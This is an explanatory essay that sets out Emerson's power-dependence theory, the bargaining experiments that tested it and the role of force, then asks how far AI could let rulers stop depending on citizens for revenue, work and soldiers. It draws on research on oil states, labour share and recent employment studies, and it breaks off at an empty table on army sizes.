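# Emerson's power-dependence theory and rulers who stop needing their citizens

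## Emerson's theory of power as dependence

Power-dependence theory is a sociological account of how one person or group gains the ability to make another do things it would rather not do. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Richard Emerson (1962) argued that A has power over B to the extent that B wants something from A and cannot easily get it elsewhere. He also argued that an unequal relation can become more equal in exactly four ways. Most of his examples are small in scale, such as children at play, a courting couple and an employee with other job offers. But he meant the theory to apply to groups as well as individuals, and he also discussed nations, castes and the labour movement.

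The encyclopedia article *Social Exchange Theory* reports that Emerson's conception of power became the basis for most later work on the subject. The article surveys the school of sociology that took up his idea, which studies social life through the rewards and costs of people's dealings with one another. Researchers on organisations applied the same reasoning to firms and the suppliers they cannot do without.

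The theory also applies to government. A ruler (the person or group that controls a state, elected or not) has usually had to get revenue, work, soldiers and officials from citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might gradually lose influence as AI takes over their work, argues that states serve human interests largely because they depend on human participation, and that AI could reduce this dependence. Judging that argument requires knowing what dependence is and how a change in it changes power, both of which Emerson defines.

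### Power belongs to a relation

Emerson begins by complaining that his colleagues wrote of power as something a person has, like height. Researchers who studied a town would ask who held power there, rank the residents by some measure of influence, and call the ranking the town's power structure.

Emerson concludes that power is a property of the relation between two parties. The same person may dominate one neighbour and defer to another, so saying that X has power is empty unless we specify over whom. Power relations also often run in circles, where X gets his way with Y, Y with Z, and Z with X, so people cannot always be ranked from most to least powerful.

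Emerson includes only what every relation has in common, so wealth, skill and charm do not appear in his theory. These traits matter in some relations but not in others. A rich man's money, for example, gives him power over somebody who needs a loan but not over somebody who doesn't.

Emerson calls the parties "actors", and an actor can be a person or a group. The same scheme can therefore cover a citizen facing an official and a whole population facing its government. But a population counts as one actor only if its members act as one, and Emerson treats their coming to do so as an event that needs explaining. Until that happens, a government has a separate relation with each of a great many people.

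### Dependence

Party A depends on party B when A has aims that B can help or hinder. This dependence rises with A's motivational investment, or how much A wants the things B can provide. It falls with availability, or how easily A can get those things outside the relation, given the time, money and effort required. An employee who badly needs a wage depends heavily on his employer if there is no other work, and much less if a rival firm nearby is hiring. A rival firm two hours away reduces his dependence less, because the travel makes the alternative less valuable.

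Emerson remarks that these two variables closely resemble demand and supply. He avoids the economic terms because he wants to include things that nobody sells. A may want oil or reassurance from B, and may not be aware of wanting it.

Emerson writes that his proposition fixes only the directions, so that dependence rises with investment and falls with availability, and that the precise form of the function is an empirical question. His wording is "directly proportional" for investment and "inversely proportional" for availability, which read strictly would make dependence investment divided by availability. But subtracting availability from investment would also respect his directions. Suppose that investment is 6 and availability 2 on some scale. Dependence is then 3 by division and 4 by subtraction. If both quantities double, the first figure stays at 3 and the second rises to 8. So when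 investment and availability rise together, as they would if a state wanted more revenue while finding new sources of it, the theory alone does not determine whether the state's dependence on its taxpayers has grown or shrunk. It gives a definite answer only when one variable changes and the other stays fixed, or when both changes push dependence in the same direction.

### Power, and the pair of equations

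Emerson defines the power of A over B as the amount of resistance in B that A could overcome. This power exists even when A does not use it, and an observer sees it only when A demands something that B does not want to do. Two parties who want the same things may go for years without either finding out how much the other would put up with.

The resistance need not concern the thing that B depends on. In Emerson's example, a person depends on another for love and respect, and the other draws that person into crime. Emerson treats power limited to certain matters, such as a boss's power to give orders only about work, as legitimate power, or authority. Later in the article, he derives authority as power that a group both backs and limits.

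The central premise joins the two definitions. The power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A, and the same holds the other way round:

Pab = Dba

Pba = Dab

Here Pab is A's power over B, and Dba is B's dependence on A. The order of the letters is reversed because A's power over B comes from B's need for A. There are two equations because each party can have power over the other. A mother has power over her child because the child needs her, and the child has power over her because she needs the child too.

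Emerson calls the equation of power with dependence a premise, but it could turn out false, because he defines its two sides separately. He defines A's power by the demands B would give in to, and B's dependence by B's wants and alternatives. B might need A desperately and still refuse A's demands. The article gives no standard way to measure either side. Emerson holds that concepts this general have no single proper measure and that each study must find its own, so any test of the theory also tests the measures chosen.

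### Balance does not mean absence of power

Emerson defines A's power advantage as A's power over B minus B's power over A (Pab minus Pba). The advantage is positive if A is stronger, negative if A is weaker, and zero if the relation is balanced.

Emerson argues that in a balanced relation each person still has power over the other, even though neither has an advantage. Suppose two casual friends each depend on the other a little, at level 1, while two people who are intensely involved with each other each depend at level 9. The power advantage is zero in both pairs, but either casual friend would easily refuse an unreasonable request, while either person in the second pair might do almost anything the other asked. Emerson's example of the second pair is Nathan Leopold and Richard Loeb, accomplices in a notorious murder of 1924. He suggests that one might even describe such people as controlled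 by the relation itself.

A second quantity, the average of the two dependences, reflects this difference. Emerson calls it the cohesion of the relation, though "mutual dependence" is a plainer name. In the example, it is 1 for the friends and 9 for the accomplices.

Later researchers mostly studied power advantage and neglected mutual dependence. Gulati and Sytch (2007) found this puzzling, since the two can vary separately and Emerson had distinguished them from the start. They studied both in the relationships between two large American car makers and their suppliers. Where mutual dependence was high, the car makers got better results from the relationship, partly because the two firms worked together more and exchanged better information. Where the car maker held the power advantage, its results were worse, the opposite of what Gulati and Sytch had predicted. Firms buying parts differ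 too much from states governing people for the finding to apply directly, but it shows that mutual dependence and power advantage can have quite different effects, and that being the less dependent party does not always improve a firm's results.

A single change can alter both mutual dependence and the balance of power. If A comes to need B less while B's need stays the same, A's advantage grows and their average dependence on each other falls, so the relation becomes more unequal and looser.

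### The third child

Emerson explains how this comes about with a story about children. A and B live near each other and like to play together. They are equally keen and equally good company, and neither has anybody else to play with. Their relation is balanced, and Emerson expects them to settle into fair rules such as taking turns.

Then a third child, C, moves into the neighbourhood and gets to know A but not B.

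A now has another playmate, C, though A and B have not quarrelled and B is as good a playmate as before. Availability has risen for A, which lowers A's dependence on B and, by the second equation, B's power over A. B still has only A. Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate. On afternoons when A plays with C, B is left alone and begins to feel how much he relies on A's company. When A and B do play, B says "yes" to A's proposals more often than he used to, and A notices. Over time, each child's self-image comes to reflect this pattern and helps to sustain it.

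Emerson points out that none of the three needs to understand this. A did not befriend C to gain power over B, and C may not know that B exists. The inequality comes from the shape of the network, in which A has two friends and B has only one. C is in the same position as B if A is his only friend in the new neighbourhood. An explanation of power that depends on someone having seized it would miss this case.

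The word "dominate" tends to hide the fact that A's power over B has not grown. In the equations, that power equals B's dependence on A, and C's arrival has not changed what B wants or where else he can get it. Strictly, then, A can overcome no more resistance in B than he could before. But B's power over A has shrunk, so B is less able to resist A's wishes with demands of his own.

### Four ways back towards balance

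Emerson thinks an unequal relation is unstable because the stronger party is tempted to use its advantage. Doing so hurts the weaker party, which leads to changes. Some of these changes reduce the advantage, and Emerson calls them "balancing operations."

A's advantage over B is Dba minus Dab, so it shrinks if B's dependence on A falls or A's dependence on B rises. Each dependence is determined by two variables, and each variable can move in only one direction that helps B, so there are four ways to reduce A's advantage.

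| Quantity | Change that reduces A's advantage | Balancing operation |
|---|---|---|
| B's investment in what A provides | falls | Withdrawal |
| Availability of those things to B elsewhere | rises | Network extension |
| A's investment in what B provides | rises | Status-giving |
| Availability of those things to A elsewhere | falls | Coalition formation |

In withdrawal, B loses interest in playing with others, worn down by A's demands and by the afternoons alone. A then has less power over him, because B no longer wants A's company as much.

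In network extension, B makes other friends, perhaps C or a new child, D. He can then turn down one of A's proposals and still have someone to play with.

In status-giving, B offers A recognition, for instance by treating him as the leader of their games, until A comes to want it and needs B to get it. Emerson says prestige works well for this because the giver gives up little and many people value it highly. He develops the idea using an imaginary group of five, in which the most valued members could leave most easily.

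In coalition formation, B and C act as one and play with A only on terms they both accept. If B refuses, A can no longer go to C instead.

Emerson distinguishes two ways B and C can come together. In network extension, they become friends, so each gains an alternative to A, and the three children form a closed triangle in which everyone has two playmates. In a coalition, B and C deal with A jointly, as a single party. The difference may be hard to see in practice, since children who are friends can easily start to gang up. But network extension lowers A's power because B and C need him less, while a coalition raises the power of B and C because A can no longer play one against the other.

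There are four operations because Emerson's definition has four variables, two for each party; a theory with a third source of dependence would have six. A row of the table can also cover more than one kind of event. Emerson's general wording for the last row is that A "is denied alternative sources", and a coalition is just the form of this that he develops. *Social Exchange Theory* leaves out status-giving and adds the division of labour, in which two suppliers who used to compete for the same buyer begin to offer different services. The buyer can then no longer replace one with the other, even though the suppliers have not united against anybody. Similarly, a rule that kept a ruler from using some substitute for citizens (anything that gives the ruler what citizens used to give) would belong in the last row, whether or not the citizens had organised.

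Emerson writes that predicting which of the four operations will occur, alone or in combination, requires knowing the conditions of the concrete case. These might include whether B lives near other children, whether A cares for praise, and whether B and C can trust each other to keep to an agreement. His only general guidance is about withdrawal, which he presumes would occur when circumstances block the other three. Emerson also sets no time scale. He claims that inequality creates pressure towards balance, not that balance will return, and an obstacle can block that pressure for a long time.

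### Cost reduction

The weaker party can also make an unequal relation easier to bear without reducing the inequality. In Emerson's example, a woman with a strict upbringing badly wants to go out with men, and a man takes her out now and then while also seeing other women. He discovers his advantage and presses her to do things that her principles forbid. She could withdraw by giving up on dating and putting her hopes in a career, and he would then lose his hold on her. Or she could revise her principles so that giving in no longer troubles her.

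Emerson calls the second course cost reduction, a change in values that lessens the pain of meeting a powerful party's demands. In the courtship, it removes one conflict but leaves the woman just as dependent, because she still wants to go out as much and has no more alternatives. She remains vulnerable to further demands. Emerson suspects the same process in the submissiveness that oppression can instil in members of low castes, in children's adoption of their parents' rules, and in people who come to identify with those who mistreat them. Cost reduction isn't always harmful in his view, since it also occurs in balanced relations, where it can deepen an attachment that both sides value.

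Cost reduction and withdrawal can look alike from outside because both leave the weaker party quiet. Emerson connects both with the lasting marks of oppression, linking the painless loss of freedom to cost reduction and lowered hopes to withdrawal. To tell them apart, one has to ask whether the weaker party still wants what the stronger one provides. A citizen who has stopped minding that the police read his messages finds it easier to obey, which is cost reduction, but if he still relies on the state for his pension and safety, its power over him is unchanged.

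### A ruler in A's place

In this case, the ruler is child A and the citizens are child B. They have long needed each other, though seldom equally. Now the ruler meets a newcomer who can do some of what the citizens did.

Some governments are already planning for this. In the essay *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) reports that the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. He also reports that Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials. These are just announcements, and in Emerson's terms a ruler's dependence on officials falls only as far as machines can do their work at a bearable cost. What would follow if AI could replace most human work is a separate,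 hypothetical question.

In these two cases the officials know what they are proposing. The example of the playmates suggests that it would matter little if they did not. A tax office that buys software only to clear its backlog still comes to need its clerks less. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that much of the change will come from ordinary pressures like this, such as the wish to cut administrative costs and the fear of falling behind other states.

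The comparison is loose in one respect. Child C wanted a playmate, so he also depended on A and might have made friends with B. An AI system is not obviously a party to a relation in that sense, but the people who build and run it are. Gunitsky argues that a ruler who automates his officials will come to depend on a small group of engineers whose work he cannot judge for himself. If so, the ruler has gained a new relation along with the new alternative, and Emerson's two equations apply to that relation too.

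Citizens face the same difficulty as B. They need what the ruler provides as much as before, but the ruler may come to need them less. B had four ways to respond, and which of them were open to him depended on the neighbourhood. Which of the four are open to citizens when the newcomer is AI and a ruler gains it?

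## Laboratory tests of the theory, and the place of force in it

If Emerson was right about the three children, whoever gains an alternative gains an advantage, even if nobody intended it. From the 1970s onwards, sociologists tested this idea by having people bargain in small networks. *Social Exchange Networks*, by Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, reviews some forty years of these experiments.

### How the experiments work

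Most of the experiments follow a design that Emerson developed in 1983 with Karen Cook, Mary Gillmore and Toshio Yamagishi. The experimenter randomly assigns each participant to a position in a network for the whole experiment. Links between the positions determine who may bargain with whom. In each round, linked participants exchange offers on how to split a fixed number of points, and if they don't agree before time runs out, neither gets anything. Each participant can usually close only one deal per round.

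Experimenters vary the shape of the network, the value of the deals and how much participants know about each other's earnings, then compare what people in different positions earn.

Emerson's three children form a simple network of this kind. A is linked to B and C, who are not linked to each other. Suppose each deal is worth 24 points and A and B take 12 each in the first round. C earns nothing, so in the next round C offers A 14. B then offers 16 to avoid being left out. The bidding can go on until B and C keep almost nothing, even if A demands nothing.

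Cook and Yamagishi later turned this reasoning into a formula. They measured each party's dependence by what it would lose if it had to fall back on its best alternative, and predicted that bargainers would settle where the two losses are equal:

A's share − A's alternative = B's share − B's alternative

If A could earn 10 points elsewhere and B could earn nothing, they should divide the 24 points 17 to 7, because each would then lose 7 by failing to agree. But in the network of three, A's alternative to B is C, who will offer just as much as B. A would lose nothing by switching, so B must also lose nothing if they fail to agree, which means B's share falls to zero. When Yamagishi and Cook tested the formula in 1993, participants in strong positions did earn more than those in weak ones.

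### Balanced and unbalanced networks

In *Power, Equity and Commitment in Exchange Networks* (1978), Cook and Emerson gave every participant the same number of possible partners and varied how much the deals were worth. In the balanced network, all deals were worth the same. In the unbalanced network, deals with one central participant were worth more than deals among the others, so the others had no equally good alternative to dealing with that participant.

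The earnings gap between the central participant and the others became very small in the balanced network but persisted in the unbalanced one. The participants did not know which position they held or how much power came with it, so the central participant cannot have earned more by deliberately exploiting that position. This supports Emerson's claim that A could come to dominate B without anyone understanding why.

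But the powerful participants took less than they could have. Once participants learned how unequal their earnings had become, those with the advantage asked for less and the others asked for more. Some participants also kept returning to the same partner, which Cook and Emerson call commitment. Commitment limited the use of power, because someone who ignores other offers gives up the alternatives that the advantage depends on. When power was unequal, women formed stronger commitments than men.

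These restraints may not protect citizens very well. Participants showed concern for fairness after the experimenter told them about the inequality, but a ruler can often hide such information. The sociologists Edward Lawler and Jeongkoo Yoon found in 1998 that commitment was stronger between partners of equal power, who dealt with each other more often. This kind of loyalty would probably weaken if a ruler dealt with citizens less and less.

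### The person in the middle

In the 1983 experiment, Cook and her colleagues tested whether the most central position in a network is also the most powerful. The network was essentially a chain of five people, numbered here 1 to 5 from left to right. Person 3 was the most central, with the shortest average distance to everybody else, but persons 2 and 4 earned the most.

Person 1 can deal only with person 2, and person 5 only with person 4. Persons 2 and 4 can therefore always turn to somebody who has no alternative and will accept poor terms. Person 3 has to match those terms or go without. At most two deals can take place in a round. When two do, both 2 and 4 take part, while 1, 3 and 5 compete to deal with them.

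Cook and her colleagues restricted what participants knew about the others' profits, so that a wish for fairness would not obscure this effect. The result suggests that a government's power depends partly on whether the people it deals with can go elsewhere and whether it can replace them, and that having everything pass through its offices is not enough.

### How well the theory predicts

The experiments support Emerson's general idea better than they support Cook and Yamagishi's formula. Neuhofer and colleagues report that when David Willer and Pamela Emanuelson compared ten theories of exchange in 2008, the formula came ninth. The top-ranked model, which Willer had helped develop, is based on how likely each person is to miss out on a deal and how strongly each will resist a poor offer. Buskens and Van de Rijt then tested their own revision of the theory on the same data, and it did better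 than Cook and Yamagishi's formula but worse than the top-ranked model.

In all these theories, a person's position is a source of power, but the theories differ in how much they predict each position will earn. The poor ranking is evidence mainly against the later formula, because Emerson left the exact form of dependence open in 1962. It is still a reason to distrust any precise figure for how much power a party gains from a new alternative.

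Emerson's original proposition has two variables, motivational investment and availability. Lawler (1992), in *Power Processes in Bargaining*, describes experiments that varied both, the first through the amount of money at stake and the second through the bargainers' alternatives. The results for alternatives fitted the theory, but those for the stakes did not. People with a lot to gain tended to work harder to overcome the power that this gave their opponent, for example by conceding less. The laboratory evidence is therefore firmer for availability than for motivational investment, and a ruler's substitute for citizens works mainly through availability.

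Lawler also found evidence that mutual dependence matters. When both bargainers had only a poor alternative, they reached agreement in, for example, 63% and 75% of cases, compared with 13% and 19% respectively when both had a good one. Neither side had an advantage in either condition, but both had less reason to settle when they needed each other less.

### Deals and favours

Bargainers in the standard experiment make binding agreements, but many exchanges outside the laboratory work more like favours. One person helps another without knowing whether, when or how generously the other will return the help. Sociologists call this reciprocal exchange, as opposed to negotiated exchange.

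Molm, Peterson and Takahashi (1999) compared the two forms of exchange in *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange*. They predicted that people would use their power less in reciprocal exchange. On average people did, though the experiment supported only some of the more specific predictions. Molm's *Power, Trust, and Fairness* (2003) reports that, compared with equivalent negotiated exchange, reciprocal exchange also produced more trust and led people to see their partners as fairer.

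A government's dealings with citizens include both negotiated and reciprocal exchange. An official works for an agreed salary, while a taxpayer hands over money without knowing exactly what the government will do in return. In the laboratory, the experimenter enforces negotiated deals, but often nobody can make a ruler keep a promise. To that extent, relations between rulers and citizens resemble reciprocal exchange, where Molm and her colleagues found less use of power. But people have a selfish reason to return favours only while they want more of them, and a ruler who no longer wanted anything from citizens would not have this reason.

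### What small groups can show about states

Experimenters assign positions at random, so they can show that position alone can produce unequal earnings. Historical comparisons can rarely show this, because a powerful ruler may differ from a weak one in many other ways.

Laboratory experiments cannot show how large the effect would be in a state. Researchers have been able to apply most of these theories only to networks of about 12 people or fewer. Participants also cannot change the rules, whereas a ruler can close a border or ban a union.

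Neuhofer and colleagues note that most experiments have allowed only one deal per round. This limit resembles a ruler's choice in filling a post, because giving the job to a machine means not giving it to a clerk. Raising revenue is different, since a ruler can tax citizens and sell oil in the same year. We can therefore learn more from these experiments about how a ruler might replace officials than about how oil money changes a ruler's need for taxes.

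The most important difference may be that rulers can imprison and kill people, while participants in the standard experiment can do nothing worse to each other than refuse a deal.

### Does a ruler with guns need to be needed?

A robber can take a stranger's wallet without offering anything in return. Why should a ruler's power over citizens depend on whether citizens need the ruler?

Emerson answers a version of this objection in a footnote. In 1959 the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven had listed several bases of social power, including "reward power", the ability to give people things they want. Emerson admits that his theory might seem to cover only reward power, but says his concept of dependence is general enough to cover "most if not all" of the forms on their list.

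Emerson does not explain how in the footnote, but his definitions suggest an answer. Staying alive is a goal that another party can help or hinder. The robber's victim badly wants to stay alive, so motivational investment is high. While the robber holds the gun, the victim cannot get safety from anyone else, so availability is low. The victim therefore depends heavily on the robber, which by Emerson's equation gives the robber great power.

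The political scientist David Baldwin was slightly more cautious. In *Power and Social Exchange* (1978), he argued that the language of exchange can describe most power relationships, but not necessarily all.

Emerson's answer works formally, but it hides an important difference between the two cases. B would lose a playmate if A moved away, whereas the victim would be better off if the robber did. The robber also creates the victim's need for safety by drawing the gun, but A could not make B want company at will.

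Lawler describes this as a difference between two kinds of cost. A person bears an opportunity cost when they lose a partner's benefits and have to settle for an alternative, and a retaliation cost when the partner destroys something they already had.

The two kinds of cost affect each other. Lawler cites a later argument of Emerson's that a person's alternatives limit how much punishment someone else can inflict on them. Emerson could write that "to use power is to lose it" because punishing people reduces what they gain by staying. Suppose a citizen gets benefits worth 10 from living under a ruler and could get 6 by moving abroad. If the ruler's punishments reduce the value of staying by 3, the gap between staying and leaving shrinks from 4 to 1. If they reduce it by more than 4, the citizen does better to leave.

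However, the argument requires a credible exit, meaning a way of leaving or withholding that is better for the citizen than submitting. A ruler who closes the border or punishes emigrants' families lowers the value of leaving. If that value falls from 6 to −10, the ruler can inflict losses of up to 20 before leaving becomes the better choice. Force can therefore increase dependence by making a person's alternatives worse.

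### When the weaker party uses force

The weaker party can make threats too. In *Exchange and Power in Social Life* (1964), the sociologist Peter Blau listed four ways for people who need a service to avoid submitting to the person who provides it. They can offer something valuable in return, get the service elsewhere, force the other person to provide it, or learn to do without it. If they do none of these, they have to comply.

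Getting the service elsewhere is Emerson's network extension, and doing without it is his withdrawal. Offering something valuable in return resembles status-giving, though Blau's version covers any service the other person wants. Blau lists coercion in place of Emerson's coalition formation.

Emerson's theory can still account for coercion by the weaker party. A ruler wants order, and citizens can withhold it by rioting or blocking roads. If they threaten to do so, the ruler has a new reason to want their cooperation. In Emerson's terms, the threat increases the ruler's investment in what citizens provide. Giving the ruler status has the same effect, but through praise instead of fear. Citizens therefore have some power even over a ruler who does not need their work or taxes, as long as they can cause serious disruption that the ruler cannot easily prevent.

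### Why people seldom punish

Molm writes in the chapter *Punishment and coercion* that exchange theorists had excluded punishment from their theories, which made it impossible to compare power based on punishment with power based on reward. Molm spent ten years comparing the two in experiments where participants could harm their partners as well as reward them.

One of Molm's most consistent results surprised her. People in every position seldom used their power to punish, so it had little effect. In the chapter *Dependence and risk*, she explains that a reward advantage can work without any intention to use it. When A goes off to play with C, B suffers a loss even if A means no harm. But somebody has to decide to punish, usually because a partner has failed to provide a reward.

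According to Molm, people held back from punishing their partners because they feared losing what they already received, depended on those partners, and thought coercion unfair. When she removed the risk of retaliation, people punished more often and more effectively.

The low rate of punishment in a laboratory is weak evidence of how often states punish people, since governments maintain police forces and prisons partly for that purpose. The reasons for restraint are more relevant to rulers. A ruler who needs workers risks losing their work by imprisoning them or driving them abroad. If the ruler no longer needed that work, citizens would lose bargaining power and the ruler would have one less reason to avoid using force against them. Molm did not test this on rulers, but it follows from two of the restraints she found, fear of loss and dependence on the partner.

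### When both sides can do harm

Lawler and his colleagues studied what happens when two bargainers can each damage the other. Participants represented imaginary groups in conflict and exchanged offers over several rounds. In each round they could also destroy some of the opponent's resources, up to a limit that the experimenters varied, for example between 10% and 90%.

What Lawler calls conflict spiral theory predicts that when bargainers of equal power can do each other more harm, each is more tempted to attack and expects more attacks, so both do more damage. His own theory of bilateral deterrence predicts that each fears retaliation more and expects fewer attacks, so both do less damage. The results favoured deterrence, though one of the two studies suggests that the effect appeared mainly in the later stages of bargaining, after participants had experienced the harm themselves.

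When one side could do much more harm than the other, both sides attacked more often than equals did, and about as often as each other. Lawler argues that the stronger side had less to fear from retaliation, while the weaker side expected an attack and wanted to show that it would resist. He limits this to cases where the weaker side can still do significant harm. He also assumes that attacks are mild enough that both sides can repeat them, which excludes massacres and successful revolutions.

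These results, applied cautiously to a ruler who is slowly becoming stronger, suggest that conflict might increase while citizens can still cause serious harm. Once citizens lose that ability, the deterrence experiments give no reason to expect them to keep resisting, and they may just submit.

### How far force fits the formula

Force fits Emerson's equations if safety and order count among the things people depend on each other for. Citizens depend on a ruler for public services and for not being harmed by the police, and the ruler depends on citizens for taxes, work and keeping the peace. Leaving out safety and order would make a violent ruler look weaker than he is and hide the power of citizens whose work he no longer needs.

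If we include them, though, and take every act of obedience as proof that somebody needed something, the claim that power equals dependence can never turn out false. To avoid this, a researcher would have to estimate how much harm a threat could do, and how easily people could escape it, before finding out whether they obeyed.

People also respond differently to a threat than to a withheld reward. B could lose interest in playing with A, but people can hardly stop wanting to be safe. They can more plausibly look for protection elsewhere, flee, or make an attack costly for the ruler. How costly they can make it depends partly on whether the ruler needs soldiers and police to carry out the attack, since they can refuse.

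## What rulers need from citizens, and how far AI can supply it

Rulers have mainly needed revenue, productive work, soldiers, and police and officials, and each need has given citizens a different kind of power over them. Citizens use that power when they withhold what the ruler needs, as when a town stops paying its taxes or a police officer won't fire on a crowd.

People can also benefit from a ruler's need for them without refusing anything. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) is a set of essays on what would follow if AI could do most jobs. It argues that the powerful have reason to care about ordinary people because they bring in money and affect whether the powerful keep their positions. A ruler who lives off people's earnings has a reason to build schools and roads even if nobody dares to complain.

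AI can weaken both reasons by giving the ruler another source of what citizens provide. By late 2026, it had done this far more for some needs than for others.

### Revenue

Rulers need some cooperation from the people they tax, because people have to earn the money first and collectors can't watch everyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the political scientist Margaret Levi for the view that even routine tax collection relies on most people complying without constant force. Historians of early modern England and France have traced demands for representation to monarchs' attempts to raise taxes.

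Taxes don't always lead citizens to demand democracy. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, quotes John Waterbury, who found that harsh taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts, especially in the countryside, but no pressure for democracy.

Oil states are an example of what happens when a ruler finds revenue elsewhere. Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if its government gets much of its income from abroad, usually by selling oil, and only a few of its people work to produce that income. Ross cites a researcher who found that the discovery of oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to local merchants.

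Ross tested the idea using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He compared each state's democracy score, from 0 to 10, with its fuel exports as a share of the economy. He allowed for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the state's democracy score five years earlier. A rise of one standard deviation in the export share lowered the democracy score by 0.49 points. For a state as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in the mid-1990s, the loss was 1.5 points.

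Exports of food and other farm goods did no such harm. This fits Emerson's theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to private sellers, so the ruler still has to get revenue from the population.

A weakness of Ross's method, though, is that oil states may differ from other states in ways he did not measure, such as their history before oil. One remedy is a fixed-effects model, which uses a separate baseline for each country and measures only changes within that country. Ross reports in a footnote that when he used one, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

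Haber and Menaldo pressed this point in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using fixed effects and data going back to 1800. Among 53 countries that relied on natural resources, more resource income seemed to go with less democracy in eight and more democracy in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. Across 163 countries, oil income went with slightly more democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied, using the same data, that tracking oil countries alone cannot show how oil affected them. Those countries had become more democratic since the mid-1970s, but countries without oil had democratized further and faster.

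They also argued that most of the two centuries of data had little to do with the question. Before 1918, no country produced $100 worth of oil per person in a year, and only four did so in 1949. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974.

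Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil did so at more than twice the rate of countries with it. When Andersen and Ross allowed oil's effect on democracy to change around 1980, the estimated effect after that date was negative, even with fixed effects.

The size of the effect is less certain. About $2,600 more oil income per person lowers democracy over five years by one point on a 100-point scale if the change came in 1980, or by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Andersen and Ross admit that they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause. By contrast, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil on any of three measures of political freedom.

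Andersen and Ross have the better argument on timing. Oil can hardly free a ruler from depending on taxpayers while a foreign company keeps the money. AI profits also go first to companies, so a government can fund itself from them only if it taxes or owns those companies.

Few governments are close to doing without revenue from their citizens. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, corporate taxes of every kind supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) describes taxes on labour as the largest source of government revenue. Wages also pay for much of the spending that governments tax.

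To show what automation could do to this source, Irwin and colleagues use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2025). It gives the most that a government could raise from labour as a share of GDP:

maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital owners, and ε reflects how much taxable work people give up when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and workers receive 60% of all income, the government can raise at most 0.6 ÷ 1.3, or 46% of GDP, from them. If their share falls to 30%, the limit falls to 0.3 ÷ 1.15, or 26%.

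But suppose the economy doubles in size over the same period, from 100 to 200. The most the government could raise from workers would then increase from 46 to 52, while capital owners' income would grow from 40 to 140. The government would depend less on workers, even though they could pay more tax than before, because it would have much more capital income to tax.

Some governments would not get this new money. Irwin and colleagues point out that multinational companies avoid tax by moving the ownership of digital assets to low-tax countries. If workers lost their incomes to an AI company based abroad, their government would lose revenue and have no new source to replace it. The workers would lose leverage even though the government still needed their taxes, because people who earn nothing have no income tax to withhold.

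### Productive work

A strike deprives an employer or a government of whatever the strikers would have produced. The online essay *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* argues that industrialisation made the threat of a strike unusually strong. Factories gathered large numbers of workers in cities, where they could organise, and modern states came to rely on what those workers made.

Even workers who never strike may gain from being useful. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of what automation could do to democracy, discusses the theory that owners of capital in Britain and the United States came to support redistributive policies such as universal schooling because they needed educated workers. One reason for doubt, according to the review, is that schooling takes decades to pay off and its benefits spread across the whole economy, so an individual factory owner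 had little to gain from paying for it. A state has more reason to pay if it expects to tax those pupils for the rest of their lives.

The historical evidence on work is harder to interpret than the evidence on oil. Richer countries are more often democratic, but von Knebel notes that democracy may also cause growth. He cites an estimate that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20%. Workers also became more useful while cities, literacy and mass politics were growing, so it is hard to tell how much of their political gains came from usefulness alone.

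One measure of dependence on workers is their share of national income. *Gradual Disempowerment* reports that this share has stayed at about 60% in the United States for over a century. It held steady as assembly lines and computers spread, which gives some reason to doubt that AI will displace workers. But *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest, whereas AI could eventually compete with people in almost every kind of mental work.

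AI has improved quickly at freelance work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their results are at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% that month. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

The index covers only work that a freelancer can do from a distance, so it leaves out nursing, building and most farming. It also does not measure how many workers anybody has replaced. Employment studies come closer to that, and those from 2026 give a mixed picture:

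- Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers in general.
- The Banque de France (October 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but saw no clear fall in the total number of people employed.
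- Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring there had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause.
- The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US (November 2026) counted 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the trend before the pandemic would predict. They attributed the gap to people never being hired and named AI only as a possible cause.

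If AI is having an effect, it seems to fall mainly on people looking for their first jobs. They lose leverage because somebody without a job cannot go on strike. People who keep their jobs may lose some leverage too, because an employer who could use AI for part of the work can bargain harder even before dismissing anybody, like the child with a second playmate.

Employment figures may lag behind the change in power. The Remote Labor Index may run ahead of it, because it leaves out the work an employer must do to use AI. The employer has to reorganise tasks, check the results and deal with failures, which makes AI a less valuable alternative to workers.

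### Soldiers

For much of history, rulers could fight wars with fairly small armies, and they often hired foreigners to fill them. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2012, final version 2014), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage measured the armed forces of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. The averages below are for years when these states were at war.

| Century | Average size of armed forces | Average share of population |
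|---|---|---|
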